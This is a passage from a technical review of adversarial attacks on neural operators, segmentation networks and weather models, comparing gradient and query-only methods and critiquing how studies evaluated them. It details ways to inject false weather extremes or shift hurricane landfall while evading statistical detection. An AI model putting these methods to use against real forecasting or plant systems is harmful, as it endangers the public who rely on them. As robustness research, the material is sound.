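S-DeepONet is a harder test because a strong attack on it has to combine several inputs, but the gradient still shows which heat-flux values matter. Roy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the length of each flux value's Jacobian column and how often DE selected that value to change. An attack that ranked the flux values by this length would have picked mostly the same ones as DE.

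PGD's step size may have limited it. The flux values that matter most are at the end of the channel, where the original flux is close to zero, which is about two standard deviations below average. A single DE mutation can raise such a value by three standard deviations, to one above average. PGD can move an input by at most $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ standard deviation from its starting point. If PGD starts at the original reading, it only just reaches the bottom of the permitted range.

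A random start within that range gives PGD an even chance of being able to reach the top with one input, and a one-in-eight chance with three inputs in the same run. On average, each input would stop only a quarter of a standard deviation short, so the step size is a sufficient explanation only if the runs started near the original input.

The 30 per cent threshold exaggerates the gap between the two methods. PGD's mean error at $k=3$ was 21.7 per cent, about half the average of roughly 42 per cent for DE's successful attacks. DE's largest error on this network at any $k$ was 62.8 per cent, so halving all of its errors would leave almost none above 30 per cent. A twofold difference in error can therefore produce success rates as far apart as 94 and 6 per cent.

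Dropout is another possible cause. It switches off a random tenth of the hidden values during training, and users normally disable it afterwards. Roy and colleagues mention that gradients can vanish "with dropout active during attack" but don't say whether it was on in the PGD runs. Dropout was probably off for DE, because five DE runs with different random seeds gave the same mean error on POD-DeepONet to three decimal places at $k=3$ and above. If it was on for PGD, the two attacks were not run on the same model.

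For NOMAD at $k=1$, PGD succeeded on eight cases and DE on six. With only one input to change, DE's search should be close to exhaustive, and its success rate was the same across five seeds. PGD should therefore not have found more unless it had looser limits or different test cases.

### When a query attack beats a gradient attack

Researchers who test defences treat a result like this as a warning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven appeared robust because gradients were no longer useful for attacking them, although successful perturbations still existed. Adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

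This problem is called gradient masking. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, because an attacker with the weights can do everything a query-only attacker can and can also use gradients. They say the opposite result is strong evidence of masking. If the gradient attack does worse, either the gradients are misleading or the attack is badly configured. In both cases, its success rate understates what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

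The heat-exchanger results show three of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Roy and colleagues did not report the tests for the other two.

| Warning sign | Heat-exchanger result |
|---|---|
| A query attack beats a gradient attack | DE won 12 of 16 comparisons |
| Random guesses succeed where gradients fail | On POD-DeepONet, random changes caused larger mean errors than PGD at every $k$ |
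| A larger budget does not raise success | From $k=1$ to $k=3$, PGD fell from 6 to 0% on POD-DeepONet and from 8 to 6% on S-DeepONet |
| One step beats many steps | No success rates for FGSM |
| An unlimited attack still fails sometimes | No tests beyond one standard deviation from the average |

The second sign is especially strong evidence, because 50 random guesses take far less computation than 100 gradient steps. The reported random errors appear to be the best of the 50 guesses for each case. A single guess at $k=1$ has only a 1 in 102 chance of changing POD-DeepONet's sensitive input, so the average error over all guesses would be about 0.1 per cent instead of 4.9.

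There are two reasons not to apply the rule mechanically here. First, the classifier results above show that a query-only search can win under a sparse budget even against undefended models, because PGD struggles to choose which inputs to change. Second, Athalye and colleagues studied defences, many of which had features that disrupt gradients, such as steps with no derivative or random changes to the input. The heat-exchanger networks have no defence, so a badly configured attack is a more likely explanation than masking.

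Long chains of computation can also cause gradient masking, and S-DeepONet's recurrent layer has 100 steps. But a small gradient is misleading only if the output is sensitive to that input. DE's selections suggest that S-DeepONet responds weakly to the early flux values, in which case the small gradients for those values are accurate.

Sun's attacks show that gradient methods can work on neural operators, which have large outputs, when the number of discrete changes to the input is limited. On Darcy flow, the mean error against the solver rose from 0.031 with 100 flipped grid cells to 0.077 with 875. Sun did not run a query-only attack on the same problem, so these results don't show which kind is stronger.

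### What the random control shows

Roy and colleagues argue that DE exploits structure in the networks because it succeeded up to 98 times as often as the random control. But they gave the control 50 evaluations per case and DE up to 60,000. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 random trials per input.

At $k=1$, random changes would probably match DE if given more trials. With 6,000 trials, each of the 102 inputs would receive about 59 random values, and the best of these would typically lie within 0.04 standard deviations of the end of the range. At $k=3$, there are 171,700 possible sets of inputs, so 18,000 random trials would have only about a 10 per cent chance of trying any particular set. DE's 94.5 per cent success on S-DeepONet at $k=3$, compared with 1.0 per cent for random changes, is therefore better evidence than the $k=1$ result that its search is effective.

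### Tests that would separate the explanations

A researcher with the four networks could find out why PGD lost with a few inexpensive tests:

1. **Check the gradients.** Nudge each input slightly and compare the measured slopes with the backward pass, which takes 103 queries per case. If they agree, the gradients are correct.
2. **Give PGD the inputs that DE chose.** PGD would then only have to set their values. If it matched DE, its problem was choosing the inputs. If it still failed, the cause would be the step size, the starting point or the gradients.
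3. **Let PGD finish.** Turn dropout off, start from a small random perturbation, and increase the number of steps until doubling it no longer raises the success rate, as Carlini and colleagues advise.
4. **Use a stronger baseline.** Run Sparse-PGD or Gradient-guided Random Search with as many passes as DE.
5. **Compare case by case.** Averages hide whether the two attacks succeed on the same inputs. If PGD succeeds on cases where DE fails, an engineer should run both.

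Roy and colleagues also list Carlini-Wagner among the gradient attacks that face difficulties on neural operators, but report no success rates for it. FGSM would need changes to be included in the comparison, because it normally alters every input.

### Many of the successful attacks may not be errors

Roy and colleagues measure success by L1, which counts a correct response to a changed input as damage. This matters most at $k=1$. All the successful single-input attacks on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or temperature to a value well inside the range of the training data and left the heat flux as an ordinary half-sine. The resulting inputs are normal operating conditions like those the networks learned from, and the networks' average error on such inputs is only 1.3 to 1.5 per cent.

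If the network's error is about 1.5 per cent both before and after the attack, then by the triangle inequality a 30 per cent change in its output means the true flow changed by about 27 per cent. The attack would then have found two operating conditions with different flows, both of which the network predicted correctly. The network could be unusually inaccurate at these points, but the results contain no evidence of this.

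The 27 per cent change is larger than the attack's maximum increase in inlet velocity, which is 19 per cent (from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second), probably because of the units used. Absolute pressures in the training data range only from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a spread of 4 per cent, yet Roy and colleagues report pressure errors of 53 to 73 per cent. They must have used a rescaled pressure, such as the one the networks are trained on, which is zero in the middle of the range. On that scale, a rise from 100,800 to 101,000 pascals is a 52 per cent change.

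POD-DeepONet barely responds to heat flux, so the same doubt applies to its results at every $k$. The task for DE and PGD was in effect to move one inlet reading to the other end of its range. The comparison still shows which search was better at maximising L1, but not that the network has a weakness.

The attacks on S-DeepONet are more likely to reveal real errors. At $k=3$, about half of the successful attacks changed only heat-flux values, and these changed the predicted field by 43 per cent on average. Raising three flux values from near zero to the permitted maximum adds roughly 6 per cent to the total heat entering a typical channel. So little extra heat seems unlikely to change the true pressure and velocity that much. Running a solver on each attacked input would settle the question.

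### A defence tested against the solver

The Burgers study mentioned earlier, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, does measure errors against the solver, and it mainly tests defences. Roy and colleagues use 64 grid points and a standard DeepONet, which combines one network for the input function with another for the position in the field. The attacker adds a smooth bump to the input, using DE to choose its position and height.

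The main defence is a form of active learning that starts with 50 simulations. In each round, DE attacks the current network, the researchers run the solver on new inputs near the weaknesses DE finds, and they retrain the network on the solver's results. Each round also includes ordinary smooth inputs, and their share rises if accuracy on clean data gets worse. A second defence tries to filter out unusual bumps by passing the input through a layer that compresses 64 values to 32 and expands them again. Every version of the network had the same budget of 600 simulations.

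| Training | Error on clean inputs (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27 | 12.15 |
| Smooth inputs and random bumps | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Smooth inputs, with filter | 2.59 | 2.64 |
| Active learning | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Active learning, with filter | 1.21 | 0.83 |

The first row shows the undefended network. Most of the improvement doesn't require using DE to find training inputs. Adding random bumps cuts the error under attack from 12.15 to 4.53 per cent, and active learning cuts it to 1.74 per cent.

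The lowest figure, 0.83 per cent, can't be the worst error an attacker could cause. DE can choose a bump of height zero, which leaves the input unchanged, so an attack that maximised the error against the solver on the same test inputs would average at least the clean error of 1.21 per cent. DE may have maximised a different quantity, such as L1, and the researchers may then have measured the result against the solver. L1 attacks did not raise the solver error in Sun's Burgers tests either. An attack that maximised the solver error directly might therefore find larger errors in all five networks.

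Roy and colleagues call the results preliminary. Each result comes from a single training run on one equation, and they used DE both to find the training inputs and to test the finished networks. They did not try PGD, so the study gives no second comparison of the two kinds of attack. The attack varies only the position and height of a bump, so a researcher could check the defence without either method by testing all 64 positions at 21 heights. This would take 1,344 solver runs per input, which is feasible for a one-dimensional equation.

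## Do segmentation and weather models show the same pattern?

Segmentation and weather models show the same pattern only in part. On street scenes, a query-only attack with 50 queries does about as much damage as plain PGD, which uses the model's weights. Gradient attacks designed for segmentation do more damage than either. For weather models, the comparison is largely missing because the three studies below all assume access to the weights, and only one also tried a query-only method, which was crude.

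### Two million losses and one perturbation

A Cityscapes photograph has about two million pixels, each with its own loss. The attacker adds up these losses and follows the gradient of the sum. Each input value influences many output pixels, and a change that raises the loss at one pixel may lower it at another.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, also gives weight to pixels that are already misclassified. It equals $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. A pixel with $p = 0.9$ is still classified correctly and contributes 0.1, while one with $p = 0.01$ is already misclassified and contributes 0.99. The second pixel therefore has about ten times as much influence on the perturbation, although the attacker has little left to gain there.

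SegPGD and CosPGD modify PGD by reweighting pixels. SegPGD starts with most of the weight on correctly classified pixels and moves towards equal weights by the end, because misclassified pixels can become correct again if the attack ignores them. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted class probabilities and the correct label. With two classes, and with the weights treated as constants, the two pixels above get weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. Their contributions become 0.099 and 0.010, so the correct pixel now contributes about ten times as much as the wrong one.

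Squared error on a flow field also gives more weight to places that are already wrong, because the derivative of half the squared error is the error itself. This suits an attacker who wants a large total error, but not one who wants every region to be wrong.

Segmentation researchers usually measure damage by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they count the pixels that both the model and the true map assign to it, divide by the number that either assigns to it, and average the results over the classes. Suppose 90 of 100 pixels are road, 10 are traffic sign, and the model labels everything as road. Its pixel accuracy is 90 per cent. Its intersection over union is 90 per cent for road and 0 for signs, so its mIoU is only 45 per cent.

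### Fifty queries and a pattern of stripes

Chen and colleagues, who designed Discrete Linear Attack, found that the usual decision-based method of shrinking a perturbation while the answer stays wrong does not transfer to label maps. As the perturbation shrinks, more pixels return to their correct class, so the attacker has no single boundary to follow. Successive changes also interfere with each other, so a pixel misclassified after one step may be classified correctly after the next.

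Discrete Linear Attack instead starts from the original photograph and computes the mIoU of each returned label map. A single class label rarely responds to a small change, but among two million labels some usually do, so the mIoU works like a numerical score. The attack has two stages:

1. For the first fifth of the queries, cover the photograph with stripes one pixel wide, alternating between horizontal and vertical patterns. Raise or lower each stripe at random by the full budget, and keep the pattern with the lowest mIoU.
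2. Reverse the signs of the whole pattern, then of each half, each quarter and so on, and keep each reversal that lowers the mIoU.

A horizontal pattern on a full-size Cityscapes photograph requires choosing only 1,024 signs, while the photograph has 6.3 million input values. The table gives the mIoU in per cent after 200 queries, with each input value changed by at most 8/255. PSPNet is a convolutional network and SegFormer is a transformer.

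| Model and dataset | No attack | Square Attack | Bandits | Discrete Linear Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 77.8 | 49.2 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 80.4 | 52.2 | 36.1 | 17.8 |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | 37.7 | 25.9 | 23.9 | 9.9 |
| SegFormer, ADE20K | 43.7 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 27.9 |

The last 150 queries added little, because the mIoU of PSPNet on Cityscapes had already fallen to 2.14 per cent after the first 50. With a limit of ten queries, in which the published algorithm would try only two stripe patterns, the mIoU of SegFormer on Cityscapes fell to 18.9 per cent. Replacing the sign reversals with random updates weakened the attack by only 0.76 points. Most of the damage therefore comes from the stripes rather than the search.

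That makes Square Attack's weak result puzzling, because Square Attack normally starts with full-strength vertical stripes too. Its stripes vary in colour, while those of Discrete Linear Attack appear to shift all three colour values together, and this difference may affect how the networks respond. Chen and colleagues may also have run a version of Square Attack without the stripes. They compared their attack with seven other black-box attacks and no white-box ones.

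### Changing 4 per cent of the pixels

SegPAR is the sparse attack by Song and colleagues. It changes few pixels but sets each of their colour values to 0 or 255. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a small network proposes changes and learns from the rewards they earn:

1. Query the original photograph and divide the returned map into one region per class.
2. For each class, let the small network propose pixels to change inside that region.
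3. Apply the proposals, query the model, and compute a separate reward for each region.
4. Train the small network on these rewards. When they stop improving, keep the best photograph so far and start again from it.

In segmentation, the large output helps directly, because the attacker can see from one label map how the changes worked in every region. An earlier method, RFPAR, used a single reward for the whole image and tended to concentrate on a few easy areas.

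RFPAR's reward counts every changed label as progress, while SegPAR's subtracts pixels that change from wrong back to correct. If a proposal makes 100 correct pixels wrong and 80 wrong pixels correct again, RFPAR's reward counts 180 and SegPAR's counts 20. On Cityscapes, SegPAR's reward did not help every method. When Song and colleagues used it in RFPAR, the mIoU of PSPNet under attack rose from 15.3 to 17.1 per cent, though RFPAR also changed fewer pixels. When they used it in the random search Sparse-RS, the mIoU fell from 15.3 to 13.9 per cent.

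They tested 100 photographs from each dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per photograph. The Cityscapes results, in per cent, were:

| Model | mIoU, no attack | mIoU, RFPAR | mIoU, SegPAR | Pixels SegPAR changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 79.3 | 15.3 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepLabv3 | 79.8 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| SegFormer | 80.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 4.0 |
| SETR | 78.0 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 3.9 |

The last two models, both transformers, resisted better than the convolutional networks. An adversarially trained PSPNet resisted about as well as SegFormer, with an mIoU of 38.4 per cent under SegPAR.

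Song and colleagues show their comparison with white-box attacks only as a plot. SegPAR often beat PGD0, the version of PGD that keeps only the largest changes, and came close to Sparse-PGD. Each attack had 1,000 steps in total, but the white-box attacks started over at each of five sparsity levels, with 200 gradients per level. SegPAR carried its progress forward, so it had used up to 1,000 queries by the last level. PGD0 also split its 200 gradients into 20 restarts of ten steps each. All the white-box attacks used ordinary cross-entropy, without the reweighting described above. The plot is therefore good evidence that an attacker who sees only label maps can mount a strong sparse attack, but it is weak evidence of how much gradients could add.

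### Two attacks through substitute models

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, built a transfer attack on up to six substitute models and used a few queries to decide how much each should count. Their attack works as follows:

1. Give every substitute model a weight, and run PGD on the weighted sum of their losses.
2. Send the result to the target and record the target's loss.
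3. Raise or lower one weight, run PGD again, and query the target again. Keep the weight that gives the best result.
4. Move on to the next weight, up to a total of 20 queries.

The attack uses its queries to search over at most six weights, and uses the substitute models' gradients to adjust the 1.6 million input values of a 512 by 1,024 photograph. Trying both directions for six weights takes 12 queries, so 20 queries do not complete two rounds. The method saves queries but needs more computation. If each PGD run took 20 steps, 20 queries with six models would need 2,400 gradients. The method as written also uses the target's loss, which requires class scores, although an attacker who saw only labels could try the mIoU instead.

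Cai and colleagues report white-box and black-box results in one table. The figures below are mIoU in per cent on Cityscapes, again with a budget of 8/255. The targets are two PSPNets, whose main image-processing parts have 50 and 101 layers. DS is a gradient attack designed for segmentation. In the first two rows, the attacker has the weights of the 50-layer model and transfers the perturbation to the 101-layer one.

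| Attack | 50-layer target | 101-layer target |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.43 (white-box) | 24.18 (transfer) |
| DS | 0.82 (white-box) | 8.04 (transfer) |
| Six substitutes, no queries | 3.62 | 4.91 |
| Six substitutes, 20 queries | 0.90 | 1.55 |

With 20 queries, the ensemble almost matched the best white-box result without using the target's weights. The conditions favoured transfer because every substitute model had the same 50-layer part as one of the targets and was trained on the same kind of street scenes.

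This table also allows a rough comparison between Discrete Linear Attack and white-box attacks. With 50 queries, Discrete Linear Attack reduced a PSPNet to 2.14 per cent, compared with 3.43 per cent for plain PGD and 0.82 per cent for DS. The two studies used the same budget but different test photographs and perhaps different image sizes, so the gap between 2.14 and 3.43 means little. The larger gap between PGD and DS comes from a single study, and it suggests that a gradient attack needs a suitable loss before its result can show much about the value of gradients.

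Targeted attacks were harder. Cai and colleagues tried to turn the largest region, often road or building, into the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability there. On the 101-layer PSPNet, an attack using five substitute models converted 24 per cent of that region's pixels without queries and 69 per cent with 20 queries.

In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and Shin (2025) describe an attack that sends no queries to the target model. It runs PGD on one substitute model but attacks that model's intermediate features, the lists of numbers that describe each part of the picture before the model assigns classes. They noticed that two cars in different places produce nearly identical features. As a result, an attack on the final labels tends to repeat the same perturbation on both cars, and that perturbation may not work on a different target model.

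FSPGD therefore combines two objectives. The first makes the features of similar objects less alike, and the second pushes the features at each location away from their original values. The weight shifts steadily from the first objective to the second as the attack proceeds. The gradient of the second objective is zero at the unperturbed input, as it is for L1, because similarity to the original features is greatest there. FSPGD avoids this problem by starting from a random perturbation and giving the second objective no weight in the first step.

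Because the loss compares every pair of locations, the work of computing it grows faster than the output. A feature grid of 64 by 128 locations has about 67 million pairs, and doubling the picture's height and width raises that to over a billion. The cheap gradient principle still holds, but the function to differentiate is much larger. Park and colleagues report that FSPGD transfers better than SegPGD and CosPGD on Cityscapes and on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

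### Three attacks on weather forecasts

Several leading weather models are public, so all three studies assume an attacker who has the weights. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* attacks GenCast, a diffusion model from Google. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) attacks two smaller forecasting setups. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called WAAPO to attack FourCastNet, a neural-operator model.

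| | GenCast attack | FABLE | WAAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| Input values | Over 10 million | 15,840 or 24,576 | 20.8 million |
| Output values | Over 5 million per 12-hour step | 15,840 or 24,576 per forecast | 20.8 million per 6-hour step |
| Gradient steps | 50 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Computing time | Not given | 346 or 113 seconds per 500 steps | Not given |
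| Query-only baseline | None | Best of many random perturbations | None |

### Shortening GenCast's sampling to get a gradient

GenCast needs 40 denoising steps for each 12 hours of forecast. A two-day forecast therefore takes 160 runs of the network, and an exact gradient would have to pass back through all of them.

The attack replaces the 40 denoising steps with two. For each 12-hour forecast, it picks one noise level at random from the upper half of the range and one from the lower half. It adds noise at the higher level, removes it down to the lower level, and then removes the rest. A two-day forecast then takes eight runs of the network. If a gradient takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, the 50-step attack takes about as much as 1,200 runs, or seven or eight ordinary two-day forecasts.

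Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, use a single noise level. An input change can alter the forecast a great deal at high noise levels but alters only details at low ones, so a gradient from one random level varies widely from step to step. When the researchers removed their two-level approximation, the attack produced 34 per cent as much false rainfall as the full version and 59 per cent as much false wind. Removing momentum and the gradually shrinking step size reduced the false rainfall to 54 per cent of the full attack's level.

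The size of the perturbation is less clear. The study limits the "increase in noise" to 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error, the typical gap between a short forecast and the state that forecasters estimate after adding new observations. If the added noise itself were that small, it would raise the variance by about six parts in a million, which no test on a few million values could detect. Yet the study's statistical test detected 46 per cent of DP-Attacker's temperature attacks, even though on average that method reached the study's threshold for extreme temperature within the limit. The 0.25 per cent is therefore probably the rise in the total noise, which would make the added noise about 7 per cent of the background error. According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, but the algorithm alters values across the whole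 grid.

The researchers chose 100 cities at random and tried to create false extremes in their forecasts two days ahead. On average, a noise increase of about 0.08 per cent was enough for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05 per cent for rain. At the full budget, the attack raised forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, temperature by 24.6 °C, or 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. In case studies, it also removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

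False measurements do not change the weather itself, so the damage to the public is L2, the distance between the forecast and the weather that develops from the original state. L3 would instead show whether the same false data distort a physics-based forecast less, but the study did not test this.

The study ran no query-only attack. It estimates that 1,000 queries to an operational system that forecasts every 12 hours would take about 500 days. An attacker with a private copy of the model would not have to wait, but 1,000 two-day forecasts would still take 160,000 runs of the network, over 100 times as much computation as the gradient attack.

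### FABLE and a test at the heat exchanger's output size

FABLE splits the input into smooth and jagged parts with a Haar wavelet transform. For two neighbouring values, such as 10 and 14, the transform stores their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Changing the difference raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, so their average stays at 12. FABLE applies the transform along time, latitude and longitude, which gives eight components. It penalises changes to the smoother components more heavily, with weights from 0.8 down to 0.2. The printed algorithm changes the smoothest component, the average of each block, but according to the paper's discussion of running time, the attack leaves it out.

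In a test on one of the models, the penalty cut the average change to the input from 0.030 to 0.014 standard deviations and raised the error at the target only from 0.379 to 0.393. Deng and colleagues also cap the change to any single value at 2.5 standard deviations, which is far above the average change.

One of their models, CLCRN, takes 12 days of temperatures at 1,320 places in North America and predicts the next 12 days. Its output has 15,840 values, nearly as many as the heat exchanger's 15,908, but its input is 155 times as large as the heat exchanger's. The attacker tries to shift the forecast for one city by 9 to 10 degrees at its peak and keep the forecasts for all other places unchanged. The table gives averages over 4,800 attacks, in standard deviations. Each of the two error columns sums the errors over all the values it covers.

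| Attack | Error at the target | Error elsewhere | Average input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.014 |
| Gradient descent with Adam | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.015 |
| PGD | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.035 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 1,496 | 0.100 |
| Best of many random perturbations | 2.22 | 288 | 0.062 |

The last row shows the only query-only attack in the three weather studies. The attack adds random noise to the input many times and keeps the version whose forecast comes closest to the target. Its failure is expected with 15,840 inputs, because the best of 500 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with the gradient. With the heat exchanger's 102 inputs, the cosine would be about 0.3.

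For precipitation, by contrast, no method stood out at hitting the target. Errors there ranged only from 63 for the best gradient attack to 71 for FGSM, and random noise (69.0) did slightly better than FABLE (69.4). Random noise again did far more damage elsewhere.

The timings of Deng and colleagues are also evidence against the claim by Roy and colleagues that a large output makes gradients slow. On CLCRN, 500 steps of random noise took 144 seconds and 500 steps of PGD took 499 seconds, so a gradient step took 3.5 times as long as a step with only a forward pass. On an adapted FourCastNet with 24,576 outputs, the ratio was 3.7. FABLE's ratios were 2.4 and 2.8. These figures are close to the usual estimate for a gradient and far below the 20 to 25 implied by the timings of the three non-recurrent heat-exchanger networks. One of those networks has practically the same number of outputs as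 the adapted FourCastNet, so software overhead is a more likely reason for the heat exchanger's slow gradients than output size.

A better query-only attack on CLCRN would be practical. The timings used batches of 48 inputs, so if they cover one batch, a forward pass takes about 6 milliseconds per input. Nudging all 15,840 input values one at a time would then take about 95 seconds and give the attacker the whole Jacobian. That is thousands of times longer than computing one gradient, but short enough for a direct comparison, which none of these studies included.

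### WAAPO and perturbations that are small only in total

Arif and colleagues alter FourCastNet's input to push its 24-hour forecast towards the weather 120 hours ahead. They can restrict the changes to one variable, the temperature two metres above the ground, either everywhere or only within a rectangle of 200 by 300 grid points over South America. They penalise implausible values and sharp edges.

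Restricting the attack to one variable initially made the gradients explode, becoming so large that the optimiser could not settle. Capping the length of each gradient and adjusting the step size solved this. The global temperature attack then came close to its target. The regional one changed the forecast over South America but did not reproduce the intended temperature pattern, perhaps because the model mixes in information from outside the rectangle. Success is judged from maps, and the paper gives no success rate.

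The WAAPO paper describes its perturbations as smaller than ordinary random noise. Their total length is 0.565 times that of noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the global attack, and 0.105 times for the regional one. But the noise covers all 20 variables over the whole globe, while the attacks concentrate on one variable. Spread over only the values each attack may change, the typical change is 0.76 standard deviations for the global attack and 0.59 for the regional one, or about 2.5 and 2 times the noise level. The global temperature data that Deng and colleagues used have a standard deviation of 21 degrees. On that scale, WAAPO would typically change temperatures by 12 to 16 degrees, which a forecaster could well notice.

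### Input size, answers and gradients compared

Whether a query-only attack can work depends more on how many values it has to search over than on how many inputs the model has.

| Attack | Input values | Numbers searched with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, three changed inputs (heat exchanger) | 102 | 6 |
| Ensemble attack (street scenes) | 1.6 million | Up to 6 |
| Discrete Linear Attack, horizontal stripes (street scenes) | 6.3 million | 1,024 |
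| Random noise (CLCRN) | 15,840 | 15,840 |

Segmentation researchers have found simple patterns that do great damage, so they only need to search a small part of the input space. There may be no equivalent patterns for weather models. Arif and colleagues note that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 barely affects FourCastNet's average forecast, whereas random stripes at full strength ruin a PSPNet's segmentation within a few queries. Smooth patterns of pressure or temperature are an obvious thing to try, since weather varies smoothly from place to place.

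The models also return different kinds of output. A heat-exchanger network and a weather model return real numbers, so an attacker can measure columns of the Jacobian. If a segmentation model returns only labels, an attacker can't see small responses but can still count how many labels change and see where. In practice, real-valued outputs have helped least where the input is largest. For GenCast, measuring one column of the two-day Jacobian takes 160 network runs, and there are over ten million columns.

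Gradient attacks worked on both segmentation and weather models. PGD reduced a PSPNet to 3.4 per cent mIoU, and gradient attacks changed forecasts from models with up to 20.8 million outputs per step. Researchers found remedies for the difficulties caused by the loss in segmentation, random sampling in GenCast and exploding gradients in FourCastNet. The heat exchanger result, where PGD was beaten, most resembles the results of sparse attacks on street scenes, where SegPAR often beat PGD0 but not Sparse-PGD. In the heat exchanger study, Roy and colleagues also limited how many inputs could change, but they did not try a gradient attack built for that limit.

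## When is access to the model's internals needed?

Whether an attack needs internal access depends on its purpose and on how long the alternatives take. An outsider who wants to mislead a deployed model needs only one input that works, and can often find it without the weights. But a researcher who claims that no such input exists needs the strongest search available, which normally uses gradients.

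### Attacking, testing and defending

Real attackers prefer methods that take the least total effort and are easy to automate, according to work that Suya and colleagues cite. If the weights are public, as they are for several weather models, gradient methods are the obvious choice. Otherwise the attacker can query the system or develop the attack on a substitute model.

An engineer testing their own model usually has the weights. Carlini and colleagues explain why random tests are not enough. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. A query-only search does better than random tests and also works on a vendor's compiled software. Any failure it finds is real, but if it finds none, a stronger search might still find one.

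Showing that a defence works is harder, because the claim covers every attack within the stated limits, including untried ones. Carlini and colleagues say researchers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They recommend white-box tests because a model that withstands an attacker with the weights also withstands one without them, but the reverse does not hold.

The attack must also be adaptive. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who uses that knowledge. Against the bump filter in Roy and colleagues' Burgers study, for example, an adaptive attacker would compute gradients through the filter and the network together to find bumps that survive the filter. Roy and colleagues tested their defences only with differential evolution (DE), the same search that had chosen some of the training inputs. Carlini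 and colleagues warn that using the same attack in training and testing probably overstates robustness.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. Adding a fixed secret field to every prediction would fail the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the prediction should be can subtract it from the output to recover the secret. The weights of a heat-exchanger network are also a poor secret, because replacing them takes about seven hours of training and an attacker may be able to train a close copy from the network's outputs.

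Query attacks are useful as a check on the white-box result because they can expose gradient masking. But some models also defeat current gradient-free attacks, and Carlini and colleagues say the most common are those with built-in randomness. They recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack, one label-only attack and one transfer attack from a substitute model as similar to the defended model as possible. Athalye and colleagues advise counting a case as robust only if every attack fails on it.

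### A rule for comparing costs

The forward pass is a convenient unit for comparing the two kinds of attack. If one gradient takes as much computation as $c$ forward passes, then

$$\text{gradient attack} \approx c \times \text{steps} \times \text{restarts}, \qquad \text{query attack} = \text{number of queries}.$$

With $c=3$, 100 steps of PGD take about as much computation as 300 forward passes. DE may use 6,000 to 60,000 forward passes on the heat exchanger, as much computation as 20 to 200 such PGD runs. If the system is remote, each query also adds a delay and a fee.

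The advantage shrinks if $c$ is larger in practice. Roy and colleagues report 50 milliseconds per step for the heat exchanger, which makes $c$ 25 and means PGD takes the equivalent of 2,500 forward passes. On S-DeepONet, with its slow recurrent layer, $c$ is 246 and PGD takes the equivalent of 24,600 forward passes, which is more than DE needs for one changed input but less than it needs for ten.

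The table compares several query attacks from earlier sections with the 300 forward passes of a PGD run.

| Target | What the attacker sees | Method | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat exchanger, 102 inputs | Full field | One Jacobian for the whole attack | 103 |
| Heat exchanger, 102 inputs | Full field | New Jacobian at each of 100 steps | 10,300 |
| Heat exchanger, 102 inputs | Full field, used only for its error | DE, one to ten changed inputs | Up to 6,000–60,000 |
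| Photograph classifier, 268,203 inputs | All scores | Square Attack, any wrong label | 197 (mean) |
| Photograph classifier, 268,203 inputs | All scores | NES, chosen label | 11,550 (median) |
| Photograph classifier, 268,203 inputs | Top label only | NES, chosen label | 2.7 million (median) |

An attacker who measures the Jacobian once and reuses it needs $d+1$ queries for a model with $d$ inputs, which takes less computation than 100 steps of PGD when $d$ is below about 300. This method depends on the model responding almost linearly, as the heat-exchanger networks seem to. If the attacker has to measure the Jacobian again at every step, PGD takes less computation for any model with more than two inputs.

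On an undefended classifier, PGD often succeeds within five steps, equivalent to about 15 forward passes. Square Attack also appears to beat PGD only because the rule counts all 100 PGD steps.

The less the model returns, the more queries an attack needs. Suya and colleagues report that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost every time. Their adaptation of Square Attack to use only the top score usually did worse than a label-only attack, even though it had more information.

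Delay depends on how many queries the attacker can send at once. If a remote service takes an extra 100 milliseconds to reply, sending 6,000 queries one after another adds ten minutes. DE can send each generation of 40 candidates together, so its 150 generations add only 15 seconds. Square Attack cannot do this, because each proposal depends on the answer to the previous one. At a tenth of a cent per query, 60,000 queries would cost 60 dollars however the attacker sent them.

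### When the next reading arrives too soon

A plant's simulation surrogate receives new sensor readings at regular intervals. An attacker who tailors the perturbation to the current readings has to finish before the next ones arrive. If readings arrive every second and the attacker has a private copy of the model, the limits are:

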